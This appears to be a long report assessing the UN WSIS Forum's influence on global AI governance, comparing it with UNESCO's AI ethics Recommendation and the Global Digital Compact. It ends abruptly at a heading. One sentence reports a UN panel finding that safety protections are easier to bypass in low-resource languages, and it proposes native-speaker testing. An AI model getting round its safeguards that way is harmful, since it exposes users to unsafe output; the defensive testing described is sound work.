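# The WSIS Forum's track record and influence on global AI governance

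## What is the WSIS Forum, and what can it decide?

The WSIS Forum is a yearly United Nations meeting in Geneva on digital development. It follows up the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, leads the Forum and organises it with UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and UNCTAD (the UN trade and development body). Ministers, regulators, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of the main subjects.

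The Forum can bring people together and report on what they discussed, but it adopts no rules. Governments do not negotiate a text at the annual meeting, and the closing statement, the Chair's Summary, does not commit anyone to anything. If the Forum has changed how anyone governs AI, it has done so indirectly, through the people who attend or through higher UN bodies that do agree on texts.

The WSIS Forum convenes and reports, but it does not set norms. Convening here means getting the relevant people into one place, and reporting means recording what they did and passing the record to another body. Norm-setting means agreeing on a text that states how governments or companies should behave, whether or not it is legally binding.

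### The summit and its action lines

Governments adopted four documents at the summit. Two of them, the Geneva Plan of Action (2003) and the Tunis Agenda (2005), still organise the work. Their aim was a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society, at a time when only about 15 per cent of people used the internet.

The Plan of Action divided the field into eleven action lines, numbered C1 to C11. ITU's *WSIS+20* lists them all, including the role of public authorities (C1), infrastructure (C2), security (C5), media (C9), ethics (C10) and international cooperation (C11). C7, on applications, contains eight smaller lines, among them e-health, e-learning and e-agriculture. Counting those eight separately, along with the ten other lines, gives eighteen, the figure in *The World Summit on the Information Society*, a late-2026 blog post for the Association for Progressive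 Communications (APC), a civil society network. Its writer, who was also lead author on the UN's twenty-year review of the summit, describes the lines as areas for policy discussion rather than new institutional arrangements.

Each action line has a facilitator, a UN agency responsible for following it up. UNESCO facilitates C10. The facilitators do this work largely with their existing resources. UNCTAD's twenty-year review, *Implementing World Summit on the Information Society Outcomes*, notes that the action lines lack independent resources.

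None of the eleven lines is about AI, which was not a separate topic in 2003. Some of the people UNCTAD consulted for the review wanted to add a line on AI. Governments instead reaffirmed the existing framework in December 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 80/173 (the "WSIS+20 resolution"). So AI has no facilitator of its own in this system, and its governance fits most naturally under the ethics line.

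### A meeting without a founding text

In the Tunis Agenda, governments at the summit invited the UN Secretary-General to set up a different discussion forum, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which has met every year since 2006. They made no such provision for the WSIS Forum. According to UNCTAD, it developed in the years after Tunis because the agencies began to cluster their action line meetings, and the clustered meetings were first called the WSIS Forum in 2009.

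That first edition ran from 18 to 22 May 2009. ITU's *WSIS+10* describes it as a mix of high-level panels, action line meetings, thematic workshops, project launches and quick-fire networking. The event has grown a great deal since, and the organisers called the 2025 edition the WSIS+20 High-Level Event, but it still works in much the same way. ITU's *Agenda and Programme* explains that the 2026 programme grew out of submissions to an open consultation. A negotiating conference, by contrast, starts with a draft text and follows an agenda that leads to its adoption.

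ITU has also run meetings that produce agreed texts. Before the ten-year review of the summit, it coordinated the negotiation of a document on progress under the action lines. Gibson (2026) reported in *Global dialogue shapes unified digital policy priorities* that another ITU gathering, the World Telecommunication/ICT Policy Forum in Nassau, adopted a set of Opinions on digital policy after three days in September 2026. The annual WSIS Forum therefore produces no agreed text because of how it is designed, not because ITU lacks experience in producing one.

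### From a session in Geneva to a UN resolution

Discussions at the Forum can still reach the bodies that do agree on texts, but the route is long and most of the content is lost along the way.

The facilitators first hold sessions on their action lines and publish the outcomes. On the last day the chair, usually a minister, sums up the week. In 2026 the chair was Raafat Hendy, Egypt's communications minister, whose *Chair's Summary for the WSIS 2026 Forum* (2026) is a two-page closing speech. Hendy hoped that it would "serve as a practical guide for shared priorities". Governments did not have to accept its wording and are not required to act on it.

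UNCTAD's staff then write the UN Secretary-General's report on progress since the summit. The latest, *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* (2026), draws on contributions from 32 organisations, including ITU. It covers the July 2025 Forum in part of one paragraph, which gives the attendance, the number of sessions and a sentence of priorities that includes "ethical artificial intelligence and emerging technologies". An official who relied on that paragraph would learn that people at the Forum in Geneva had discussed AI ethics, but not what they concluded.

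The report goes to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which reviews progress on the summit's goals and is where governments start to negotiate. According to the CSTD's *Report on the twenty-ninth session* (2026), members discussed the Secretary-General's report on 21 April 2026, with the head of ITU's WSIS division on the panel. Brazil and Switzerland led informal consultations on a draft resolution, which the CSTD adopted on 24 April. Guatemala, Paraguay and Ecuador dissociated themselves from paragraph 9, which deals with the gender digital divide and with violence against women and girls through technology. States do this when they think the wording may matter later, and they have no need to do it with a Chair's Summary.

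The CSTD's draft then went to the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the UN organ that oversees the follow-up to the summit. ECOSOC adopted it on 21 July 2026 as resolution 2026/13, *Assessment of the progress made in the implementation* (2026), with the disputed paragraph 9 still in place. The General Assembly is the highest body in this process. UNCTAD notes that the Assembly often builds on ECOSOC's resolution in its own yearly resolution on digital technologies. About once a decade, the Assembly also negotiates an overall review, as it did in 2015 and 2025 and will do again in 2035.

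In those review years the Forum has a more direct route to the Assembly. The Assembly listed the July 2025 event among the inputs to the WSIS+20 resolution, along with the CSTD's review, that year's IGF and a UNESCO consultation. The event's chair, South Africa's communications minister Solly Malatsi, also spoke at the Assembly's meeting in December. This is the closest the Forum comes to a negotiated text, though it is only one of several inputs and does not write the resolution.

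In ordinary years, the Forum's timing limits its influence on ECOSOC's resolution on the summit. The 2026 Forum closed on 10 July, eleven weeks after the CSTD had settled the resolution's wording and eleven days before ECOSOC adopted it. Governments used to negotiate the CSTD's resolution every year but will now do so every second year, according to USCIB (2026), a US business association. The Secretary-General's report has moved to the same two-year schedule. The last report appeared in February 2026, and ECOSOC has set the next review of the resolution for 2028, so the discussions at the July 2026 Forum will probably not appear in a report for about a year and a half, and will then share a paragraph with the 2027 Forum.

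The CSTD will still discuss progress every year, and it will receive information directly from the action line facilitators and the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), not through the Forum. The facilitators must brief it annually and must bring it road maps for their action lines in 2027, with targets and indicators. UN agencies coordinate their digital work in UNGIS, and ITU provides its secretariat. UNGIS's *Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026) records that in April 2026 the group presented the CSTD with a plan for joining up the summit's goals with the Global Digital Compact, the digital agreement that UN member states adopted in 2024. Facilitators and UNGIS both meet during the Forum week, so the Forum is a convenient place to prepare this work, but the agencies would have to report even if the Forum did not exist.

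### Paragraph 110 and paragraph 99

The General Assembly gives its view of the Forum in two sentences, in paragraph 110 of the WSIS+20 resolution. Governments "acknowledge" the work of ITU and its three partners in establishing the Forum, which they describe as an important platform for sharing information and best practice, for dialogue and collaboration, and for developing networks and coordinating initiatives. They also call for the Forum to continue every year.

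Every function on that list is a form of convening or coordination. Governments did not ask the Forum to make recommendations, to review anyone's performance or to send its conclusions anywhere. They also did not give it a secretariat or a budget, so it still depends on ITU, its partners and its sponsors. ECOSOC repeated the description almost word for word in July 2026.

Governments use a different verb in paragraph 99, on the IGF, where they "decide" that the IGF shall be a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and with staff and resources under UN budget procedures. In the surrounding paragraphs, they ask the IGF to report to the CSTD every year and invite the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way to fund it. They also call on the WSIS Forum to take the IGF's outcomes into account, but don't ask the IGF to take the Forum's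 outcomes into account.

The IGF has no decision-making powers either, as UNCTAD points out. It publishes "messages" meant to capture the common ground from each meeting, and many of its supporters fear that negotiation would spoil the IGF. In December 2025, the IGF gained security and a fixed place in the reporting chain, while the WSIS Forum received thanks and a request to continue.

ITU has read the outcome more generously. Slides for the Forum's planning consultation, ITU's *2nd Meeting of the Open Consultation Process* (2026), are headed "A reinforced mandate for WSIS Forum". A few days earlier, in ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly’s overall review* (2026), its Secretary-General had told the ITU Council that the review provided a "renewed mandate" for the agency's leadership in carrying out the summit's goals. "Renewed" seems fair, since governments asked for the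 Forum to continue and set another review for 2035. The wording of paragraph 110 gives less support for "reinforced". The resolution assigns its new tasks, such as the road maps, to the facilitators and UNGIS. ITU is prominent in both and took over the rotating chair of UNGIS in July 2026, so its own position may well have strengthened while the Forum's stayed about the same.

### Three events in one week

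In July 2026 the Forum met in Geneva in the same week as two other meetings on AI, and the three are easy to confuse. Digital Watch's *Why Geneva’s AI week matters more than a single summit* describes them as processes that people usually treat as separate.

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025 specifically to discuss AI governance, whereas the WSIS Forum never had a founding decision from the Assembly. The UN Secretary-General hosts the Dialogue with ITU's support, according to eTrade for all's *AI for Good Global Summit*. The meeting ended with a summary by its two co-chairs.

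AI for Good, held from 7 to 10 July, is an AI summit that ITU runs with the Swiss government and more than fifty UN partners. It leans towards technology, and ITU's *Geneva becomes world’s capital of AI in July* (2026) advertised live demonstrations of AI agents and brain-computer interfaces. The WSIS Forum, which ITU and Switzerland hosted from 6 to 10 July, covered digital development as a whole, from rural connectivity to digital finance.

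The overlap makes it hard to tell which event led to a given outcome. ITU's *Highlights and Outcomes*, the official account of the 2026 Forum, gives a headline attendance figure for all three events together, and an announcement or partnership from that week could have resulted partly from any of them. ECOSOC distinguished between them in its July resolution. It welcomed the Global Dialogue and the UN's new scientific panel on AI as the platforms for international cooperation and evidence on AI governance, and in the next paragraph recognised the WSIS Forum as a platform for carrying out the summit's vision.

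### Four tests of influence

The Forum cannot make rules, but it may still influence AI governance. Officials may pick up an idea there and write it into a national strategy, or two agencies may start a project that later becomes standard practice. It is hard to distinguish this influence from activity that has no lasting effect, and Hendy himself relayed a call from the 2026 Forum for better measurement of impact. Four tests are useful for assessing the Forum and any body compared with it.

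One test is whether the body has produced an agreed text, which governments or companies accepted as their own after a chance to object. Another is whether anyone reports on how well that text is being followed, since a promise is easy to make if nobody checks it. Both tests are fairly simple to apply, because they depend on whether certain documents exist.

The third test is whether a law, a policy or a company's practice can be traced to the body, ideally because the people who wrote it named the body as a source. In the WSIS+20 resolution, for example, governments recognised that many of them had found the action lines valuable in drawing up national digital strategies. This is evidence that the action lines had influence, but that framework dates from 2003, six years before the first Forum, so crediting the annual meeting would require further evidence.

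The last and hardest test is whether the change would probably have happened anyway. A country that publishes an AI strategy a year after its minister spoke in Geneva may have been drafting it for two years, with help from UNESCO or because its neighbours had one. This can't be tested directly, but one can check whether similar countries that stayed away did the same thing at about the same time, and whether the idea was already circulating elsewhere before anyone raised it at the Forum.

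## What has the Forum changed on AI?

The Forum has generated a lot of discussion about AI, but it is hard to find a rule or policy on AI that came out of it. In 2019, UNESCO held a session there on AI ethics and Singapore won a prize for its AI governance work, but both had started their work before they brought it to Geneva. The July 2025 event may have influenced the WSIS+20 resolution, though on how UN agencies measure progress rather than on AI.

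### What the Forum produces in a week

ITU reports over 250 sessions and about 1,000 speakers at the 2026 Forum. The headline figure of 12,000 participants from 177 countries covers the Forum and the week's two other events, and includes people who followed online. ITU's *Highlights, Announcements, and Key Outcomes* (2025) gives the previous year's total for the Forum and AI for Good, counting only people on site. The two totals therefore can't show how many people came for the Forum or whether its audience grew.

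| ITU's figures | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | nearly 250 | over 250 |
| Speakers | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Ministers and deputies | 59 | 78 |
| Regulators | 56 | 46 |
| Users of the Forum's networking app | over 900 | over 1,700 |
| Headline attendance | over 11,000 on site, two events | 12,000 on site and online, three events |

The app figure gives a minimum for the Forum's own audience. ITU also counted 56 ministers and deputies at the ministerial roundtable in 2025 but only eight in 2026, when AI strategy was on the agenda. Part of the drop may come from how ITU counted, since 56 is nearly every minister who attended the Forum in 2025. Even so, the eight who attended in 2026 could speak for only a few governments.

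AI featured throughout the 2025 programme. ITU's *WSIS+20 High-Level Event 2025 Outcome Document* (2025) lists more than two dozen sessions with AI in the title, on subjects from human rights in AI standards to using AI to monitor drifting sand on farmland. UNESCO's session for Action Line C10 dealt with ethics in AI and "converging technologies". Sponsors also had their own slots, in which the United Arab Emirates presented its plan for "AI-native" government, Rwanda spoke about the role of governments in AI, and the consultancy EY covered the assessment of AI systems.

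The organisers of each session wrote up its outcomes, and ITU disclaims responsibility for them. Any recommendation in the document therefore has the organisers' backing, but not necessarily that of anyone else who attended.

The regulators' discussions come closest to practical follow-up. ITU said that their 2025 roundtable, which covered risks from emerging technologies, would inform the best practice guidelines of the Global Symposium for Regulators, a separate ITU meeting. The next year, 46 regulatory authorities discussed how to apply the 2026 guidelines. But these guidelines are about regulating digital markets in general, and ITU doesn't say which of them, if any, came from the Forum.

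### AI in the Chair's Summaries

*Chair's Summary* (Malatsi, 2025) discusses AI several times. Participants warned that many developing countries lacked the skills, local data and infrastructure to take part in building AI. Experts wanted governance that would manage risks and ensure ethical use, with better coordination among standards bodies and UN agencies. The summary also reports concern about deepfakes, AI-powered cyberattacks and systems that exclude people because of unrepresentative training data.

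He came closer to reporting a decision when he wrote that ministers "supported a draft recommendation" on ITU's role in coordinating cooperation on emerging technologies. He did not give its wording or name the body that would adopt it. Under the heading "Outcomes and Commitments", he recorded a "strong consensus" that existing meetings were indispensable, but named no government or company that had promised to do anything.

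Young participants proposed a permanent WSIS youth programme with training and mentorship in AI and green technology. Malatsi passed it on as a call from the youth sessions. The 2026 Forum again had a youth track, with over 300 participants, but ITU's account of that Forum doesn't mention a permanent programme.

In the much shorter 2026 summary, Hendy treated AI mainly as a tool for development. He said countries should work together to close the "AI divide", support local languages and data, and make sure that AI is safe, trusted and inclusive. He called for appropriate regulation of digital finance but did not mention regulating AI. His account of the ministerial roundtable is also milder than ITU's. ITU reported that ministers warned that a few large private firms were attracting most of the funding for AI infrastructure, while Hendy mentioned only a growing gap in access. Both reported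 that ministers wanted countries to share computing power and to have national systems that work together without being identical.

On AI, neither chair set a deadline, a budget or a task for anyone in particular, so a government could agree with everything they said without changing anything. Wording this general would also be hard to trace into a later law, because so many other bodies use it.

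### UNESCO's session of April 2019

UNESCO held a session on AI ethics at the Forum on 10 April 2019. That November, its member states ordered the drafting of a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which they adopted in 2021. UNESCO had started this work well before the session, so the timing is weak evidence that the session helped.

The work began with COMEST, UNESCO's commission of independent experts on the ethics of science and technology, which took on a preliminary study of AI ethics in August 2018. The study was finished by 6 March 2019, according to the UNESCO press release that UP Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* draws on. COMEST's working group had recommended a standard-setting instrument, and UNESCO planned to take the study to its Executive Board in April to open the discussion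 with member states. So five weeks before the Forum session, UNESCO was already preparing to bring the proposal to the governments that would decide on it. UNESCO's progress report for the 2019 Forum, in ITU's *WSIS Action Lines Contributing towards Empowering People and Ensuring Inclusiveness and Equality* (2019), also describes the study as complete.

According to the transcript in ITU's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), COMEST member Peter Paul Verbeek summarised the study in two minutes at the session. The ten panellists included an OECD economist, who set out five principles from the organisation's work on AI, and the managing director of the engineering association IEEE, which had just released a report on ethical design. The session was a good opportunity for people with parallel projects to learn about each other's work. However, none of the ten represented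 a national government, and national governments would cast the votes in November. Officials in the audience may have become more sympathetic to the idea, but UNESCO's later account contains no sign of this.

That account is UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working document for the experts who wrote the first draft. In it, UNESCO wrote that the COMEST study "triggered" the member states' decision. It also listed seven of its major events and event series on AI from September 2018 to December 2019, in cities including Paris, Benguérir and Beijing, but not the Forum session. The list is only a selection, so the omission would prove little by itself, but together with the dates it suggests that the session had very little effect.

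In the same document, UNESCO traced its leading role on the ethics of the information society to requests governments made at the original summit in 2003 and 2005. The summit therefore has a modest place in the Recommendation's history, through C10, but UNESCO would have had that role even without the annual Forum.

### Singapore's prize

Singapore's AI Governance and Ethics Initiatives won the C10 prize at the 2019 Forum. Digital Watch's *High-level policy session 7* (2019) summarises a session there in which Zee Kin Yeong of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority described the project. The project included an advisory council on ethics, guidance on AI frameworks, a common language for ethical issues and funding for research. Singapore must have had at least part of this in place before entering the project for the prize, so the prize could only have helped the initiatives develop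 or spread and cannot explain why they exist.

UNESCO included the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, published in 2020, in the list of sources for the experts drafting the Recommendation. Singapore probably would have made the list without winning the 2019 C10 prize, since the list also contains AI strategies, guidelines and similar documents from 26 countries that did not win it.

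A prize may still be useful. It can help officials defend a project's budget at home, or lead someone in another ministry to look the project up. The most direct evidence of its influence would be a foreign official who first learned of Singapore's framework through the prize and then borrowed from it. Researchers could also compare winners with runners-up, which the Forum calls "champions". In 2026 the Forum chose 18 winners and 72 champions from 1,595 submissions across 122 countries. If other governments copied the winners much more often than champions of similar quality, the prize would be a likely reason.

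Hendy went further and said that the winning projects "prove the Action Lines deliver real change to people everywhere". The number of entries shows that many organisations run digital projects and want recognition for them. To show that the action lines deliver change, one would also need to know which projects would not have existed, or would have done less well, without those lines.

The same difficulty applies to WSIS Stocktaking, ITU's database of digital projects from around the world. It had more than 15,000 projects by 2025, according to Malatsi. An official writing an AI policy might well find a helpful example there. But an entry is evidence only that someone started a project, not that the Forum prompted it or that another country learned from it.

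### The July 2025 event and the WSIS+20 resolution

Participants at the 2025 event had more direct access to decision-makers. Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya and Suela Janina of Albania, the ambassadors who led the UN negotiations on the resolution, came to Geneva for the event. ITU's programme listed an hour-long consultation between them and participants on 9 July and a half-hour conversation with them on 11 July.

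In Bot Populi (2025), an online magazine on digital justice, five civil society participants gave their reactions to the Forum. One of them, Philip Lee, who heads the World Association for Christian Communication, called the promise to bring the session summaries to the General Assembly in New York "hollow". He said negotiators would cut the summaries down and would also have to fit the result together with the Global Digital Compact and the outcomes of the IGF.

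Still, one of Malatsi's requests did reappear in the resolution. He had asked for clear targets for the action lines, a robust monitoring system, and road maps from the facilitators. Under paragraph 113, the facilitators must submit road maps with targets and indicators to the CSTD in 2027. This is the closest match between a request by the Forum's chair and what governments later agreed.

However, the idea could have reached the negotiators in other ways. Road maps already existed for C2, C4, C5 and C6, four action lines that ITU facilitates. UNGIS was also discussing its own contribution to the "Elements Paper", an early outline for the review. The UN agencies might therefore have got paragraph 113 without holding a public event, although a week of agreement in Geneva may have helped their case.

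The event's messages on AI are too general for this kind of matching. Participants wanted help for developing countries, attention to risks and human rights, and more international cooperation. Governments had already agreed to similar aims in the Global Digital Compact ten months earlier, so the negotiators could have taken any such language from there. Malatsi wrote that the existing action lines offered a way to anchor AI in shared values, and he did not propose a new line on AI. Governments kept the eleven lines as they were, but that was the easiest option anyway.

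### Why people go, and what they miss

People who attend the Forum seem to value it mainly for the other people there. Respondents to the CSTD's twenty-year review praised the information sharing and networking. Anriette Esterhuysen, a former head of APC, wrote in Bot Populi that the 2025 event attracted practitioners, regulators, local innovators and people from development finance, a very different group from those at the IGF. She was glad to meet telecoms regulators from developing countries who were working with local communities. Conversations like these could change what a regulator does a year later without leaving any document, which is a good reason not to conclude that the Forum has no influence.

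Esterhuysen thought the event was much weaker on analysis. The sessions "were just too short", and the aim seemed to be to bring people together rather than to understand why digital inequality is growing for many of them. In her view the IGF is better at bringing disagreements into the open, though still not good enough. Pria Chetty, who runs the policy institute Research ICT Africa, felt that issues such as the "relentless global AI arms race" and widespread surveillance should have been central.

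Both women wrote as members of the Global Digital Justice Forum, a campaigning network, so they are not neutral observers, but their criticism is consistent with the Chair's Summaries. A meeting that avoids its participants' disagreements tends to end with statements everyone can accept, and these rarely give a government a reason to change its AI policy.

A year later, Gahnberg (2026) argued in *The Need to Reimagine the WSIS Forum* that the Forum risked being overlooked amid the AI events around it. The 2026 Forum spent two days at ITU's headquarters and then moved to the Palexpo exhibition centre, which added to the sense that it had "taken a back seat". The sessions on the action lines, which he thinks should be the focus of the week, had short slots and competed with many parallel events. Gahnberg works for the Internet Society, one of the Forum's sponsors that year, and he praised the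 organisers for what they manage with limited resources. He would like the Forum to hold fewer workshops and return to reviewing progress on the action lines.

### The road maps due in 2027

The road maps in paragraph 113 address these criticisms better than anything else so far. The facilitators held a closed meeting about them during the 2026 Forum. Gahnberg wants the road maps to measure results, such as the number of people connected, rather than the number of workshops held. Ministers at the Forum would then respond to the gaps the figures reveal. The Internet Society has drafted an example for internet exchange points, the facilities where networks exchange traffic.

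Good AI governance is harder to measure than the number of exchange points. Much of the work on AI ethics would belong in UNESCO's road map for C10, but C10 was not among the four action lines that Malatsi mentioned in 2025 as having road maps. UNESCO could count the countries that have a policy on AI ethics, but finding out whether officials and companies follow those policies would be more useful and much harder.

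Even good indicators for C10 would measure progress on the action line, to which UNESCO's advisers and national politics also contribute. To learn what the Forum adds, ITU would have to ask the officials who attended, perhaps a year later, what they had done differently as a result.

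## How does the Forum compare with UNESCO's Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact?

Both agreements have had a more visible effect on AI governance than the Forum has. Governments negotiated UNESCO's Recommendation paragraph by paragraph, and dozens of countries have since started using it to examine their AI policies. Within two years, the Compact led to a UN scientific panel on AI and a new UN meeting on AI governance. But neither text is legally binding, and it is much harder to show that either has changed a law or the way a company builds AI.

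### How governments negotiated the Recommendation

According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the organisation appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, four months after its member states had requested the Recommendation. The experts finished a first version by May and revised it after a worldwide consultation that summer. UNESCO then sent the draft to its member states, and 48 of them commented.

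Representatives of 102 member states met online in April 2021 to settle the text. They got through only a small part of it in the first week, so they kept working until a second session in June. They spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Many delegates withdrew amendments that nobody else supported. The Recommendation therefore easily passes the first test, which is whether there is an agreed text.

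Some objections concerned specific provisions. Singapore worried that a passage on sharing code or datasets when AI seriously threatens human rights could infringe privacy and intellectual property. Japan thought it was too early to rule out legal personality for AI systems. Both provisions stayed in the text. Russia and Iran wanted a paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation, but a large majority refused, arguing that the text was non-binding and that each country's laws would be respected anyway. The lack of legal force probably helped governments agree on firmer wording than they would have in a treaty.

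The World Summit on the Information Society played only a small part in the talks on UNESCO's Recommendation. Iran asked for the preamble to mention the Tunis Agenda but missed the deadline for amendments, so the chair could not put the request up for discussion. The final preamble cites the General Assembly's 2015 review of the summit in a long list of earlier declarations and resolutions, but it does not cite the Forum. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, was not a UNESCO member at the time and attended as an observer.

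### What UNESCO asks of governments

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which UNESCO's General Conference adopted on 23 November 2021, asks member states to apply it voluntarily and to take whatever steps are needed to put its principles into effect, including new laws. It covers eleven policy areas, among them data, health, gender, the environment and ethical impact assessment, which examines how an AI system could affect people. It deliberately avoids a single definition of AI because any definition would have to change with the technology.

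The text also offers guidance to companies but relies on governments to involve them. A company that ignores one of the text's principles breaks no rule unless its own government has written that principle into law.

Even so, the Recommendation is specific enough that one can check whether a government has followed it. A country that gave AI systems legal personality would clearly have departed from it, while it would be hard to find a similar breach of the Chair's Summaries from the Forum.

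UNESCO has presented the Recommendation in its C10 sessions at the Forum since 2022. These sessions may reach telecoms regulators and digital ministries that otherwise have little to do with UNESCO. That is useful, but the text is already finished, so nobody can amend it at the Forum.

### Readiness assessments

UNESCO's main follow-up tool is the readiness assessment, a study of how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. The *Readiness assessment methodology* explains that UNESCO staff, guided by an expert group, turned the Recommendation's topics into more concrete indicators. UNESCO and the country then divide the work.

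Chile was the first country to complete an assessment and publish the report. Indice Latam, which tracks AI in Latin America, describes a process of four phases that took less than a year. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with the government. About 50 countries were using the method by then, 14 of them in Latin America, but this figure includes countries that had not finished. India's report came out in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi. UNESCO and the Indian IT ministry launched it together, with support from a private foundation, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact*. (CADE is a civil society project on digital governance.)

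The assessments partly meet the second test, which concerns reporting. But they are voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline, and governments that take part help to assess themselves. During the drafting, Russia complained that the monitoring section put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job. Many other states disagreed, but they also pointed out that UNESCO would work only with "interested Member States".

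UNESCO also has a stake in the results, because it designed the method, paid for the consultants in Chile and has presented Chile as an example to other countries. An evaluation by someone independent of both UNESCO and the government would be better evidence than another completed assessment.

On the third test, the assessments are easy to trace to the Recommendation, since UNESCO created them to put it into practice. What governments do afterwards is harder to trace to it, because a country that volunteers for an assessment is probably already interested in AI policy and may already be preparing a law or strategy. One could find out what the assessment changed in Chile by comparing drafts of its AI policy from before and after, and asking the officials involved which changes came from the report.

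UNESCO may also have influence through its training. An ITU page on the UN's AI training and fellowships describes a six-month programme in which officials from Africa and small island states apply the readiness assessment to problems in their own countries. UNESCO has also trained judges and other court staff in over 165 countries, using a toolkit it developed under the Recommendation. Judges who learn to question an algorithm's output may decide cases differently even if the law stays the same, but confirming this would require studying their judgments.

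Neither this follow-up nor the reporting on it requires the Forum. When the CSTD asked about obstacles to using AI in science, UNESCO cited the readiness assessments in its written reply.

### From the Compact to a panel and a dialogue

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states committed to creating an international scientific panel on AI, starting a global dialogue on AI governance, and helping developing countries build AI skills. The General Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue less than a year later. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the official website, names the Compact as the Dialogue's origin.

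Few UN texts can be linked so clearly to a result. The fourth test is harder to apply, but the Compact does well on it too. Governments had to agree to create a UN panel, and they did so in the Compact. Without it, they might have agreed on something similar later, but probably not in time for 2026.

The Panel consists of 40 independent experts. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that they completed their first report in three months. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities. The report is preliminary, and three months is a short time to assess such a large field.

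The Panel has since begun publishing shorter briefs, which may prove more useful to officials. One from November 2026 covers what countries need to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the experts found that a country does not have to develop the most advanced models itself. They also found that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little data, and they suggest developing tests with native speakers. The brief gives regulators a reason to act on Hendy's call to support local languages and data, and such tests would be a first step.

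### What the first Dialogue settled

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at the July 2026 Dialogue at more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 from nearly 170 states. Some of these figures may count registrations and others actual attendees. By any of these counts, the Dialogue drew a broad range of governments, including many with no seat in smaller groups such as the G7.

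The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
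- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring countries together.

Much of this would have been familiar to readers of the Forum's Chair's Summaries. It is also milder than what UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for. IISD reports that he set out four priorities at the Dialogue: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. The co-chairs' areas of agreement feature capacity prominently but do not include red lines, meaning things that AI should never do or that nobody should do with it.

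The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". According to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, the second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The result will feed into a high-level review of the Compact in September 2027.

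Like the WSIS Forum, the first Dialogue produced no agreed text on AI. But two named ambassadors now have a task, a deadline and a review that will consider the result, while no one has a comparable task after a Forum. The Compact's review will also be a chance to check what governments have done about their promises, so the second test will be easier to apply after September 2027.

### Arguments over dialogue as governance

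Even sympathetic observers worried that the Dialogue would be only talk. Six months beforehand, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". It called for the first two Dialogues to deliver six results, including a shared framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models. According to the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, governments spent 15:00 to 16:30 on the second afternoon continuing with the list of speakers left over from the day before, and a moderated exchange of the same length followed.

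Three legal scholars who read the statements for EJIL: Talk! found little common ground. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Participants also offered little on where governments should deal with AI that threatens peace or security. The scholars thought access to AI was the one recurring theme on which governments could make real commitments.

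Some of the same writers also defend the Dialogue. The EJIL: Talk! article describes it as a space where governments can compare their approaches to regulation and, where appropriate, make them compatible. It argues that much of international AI governance has so far taken place in fairly exclusive groups. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on human rights in the technology sector, notes that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Even if its first meeting settles nothing, the Dialogue gives governments outside the G7 a worthwhile chance to object before others set the rules.

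The Dialogue produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives on AI governance. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that this cannot counter the dominance of the United States and China in AI, but argues that it could strengthen other countries' collective position, for instance through shared minimum standards for safety.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, points out that including every country gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum every government will accept. This is the Dialogue's main difficulty, and the Forum has mostly dealt with the same problem by not asking governments to agree. The second Dialogue will have to ask them, so its supporters' case will be easier to judge after May 2027. If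 governments agree only that AI has benefits and risks, that will prove the critics right.

### Paragraphs 84 to 87

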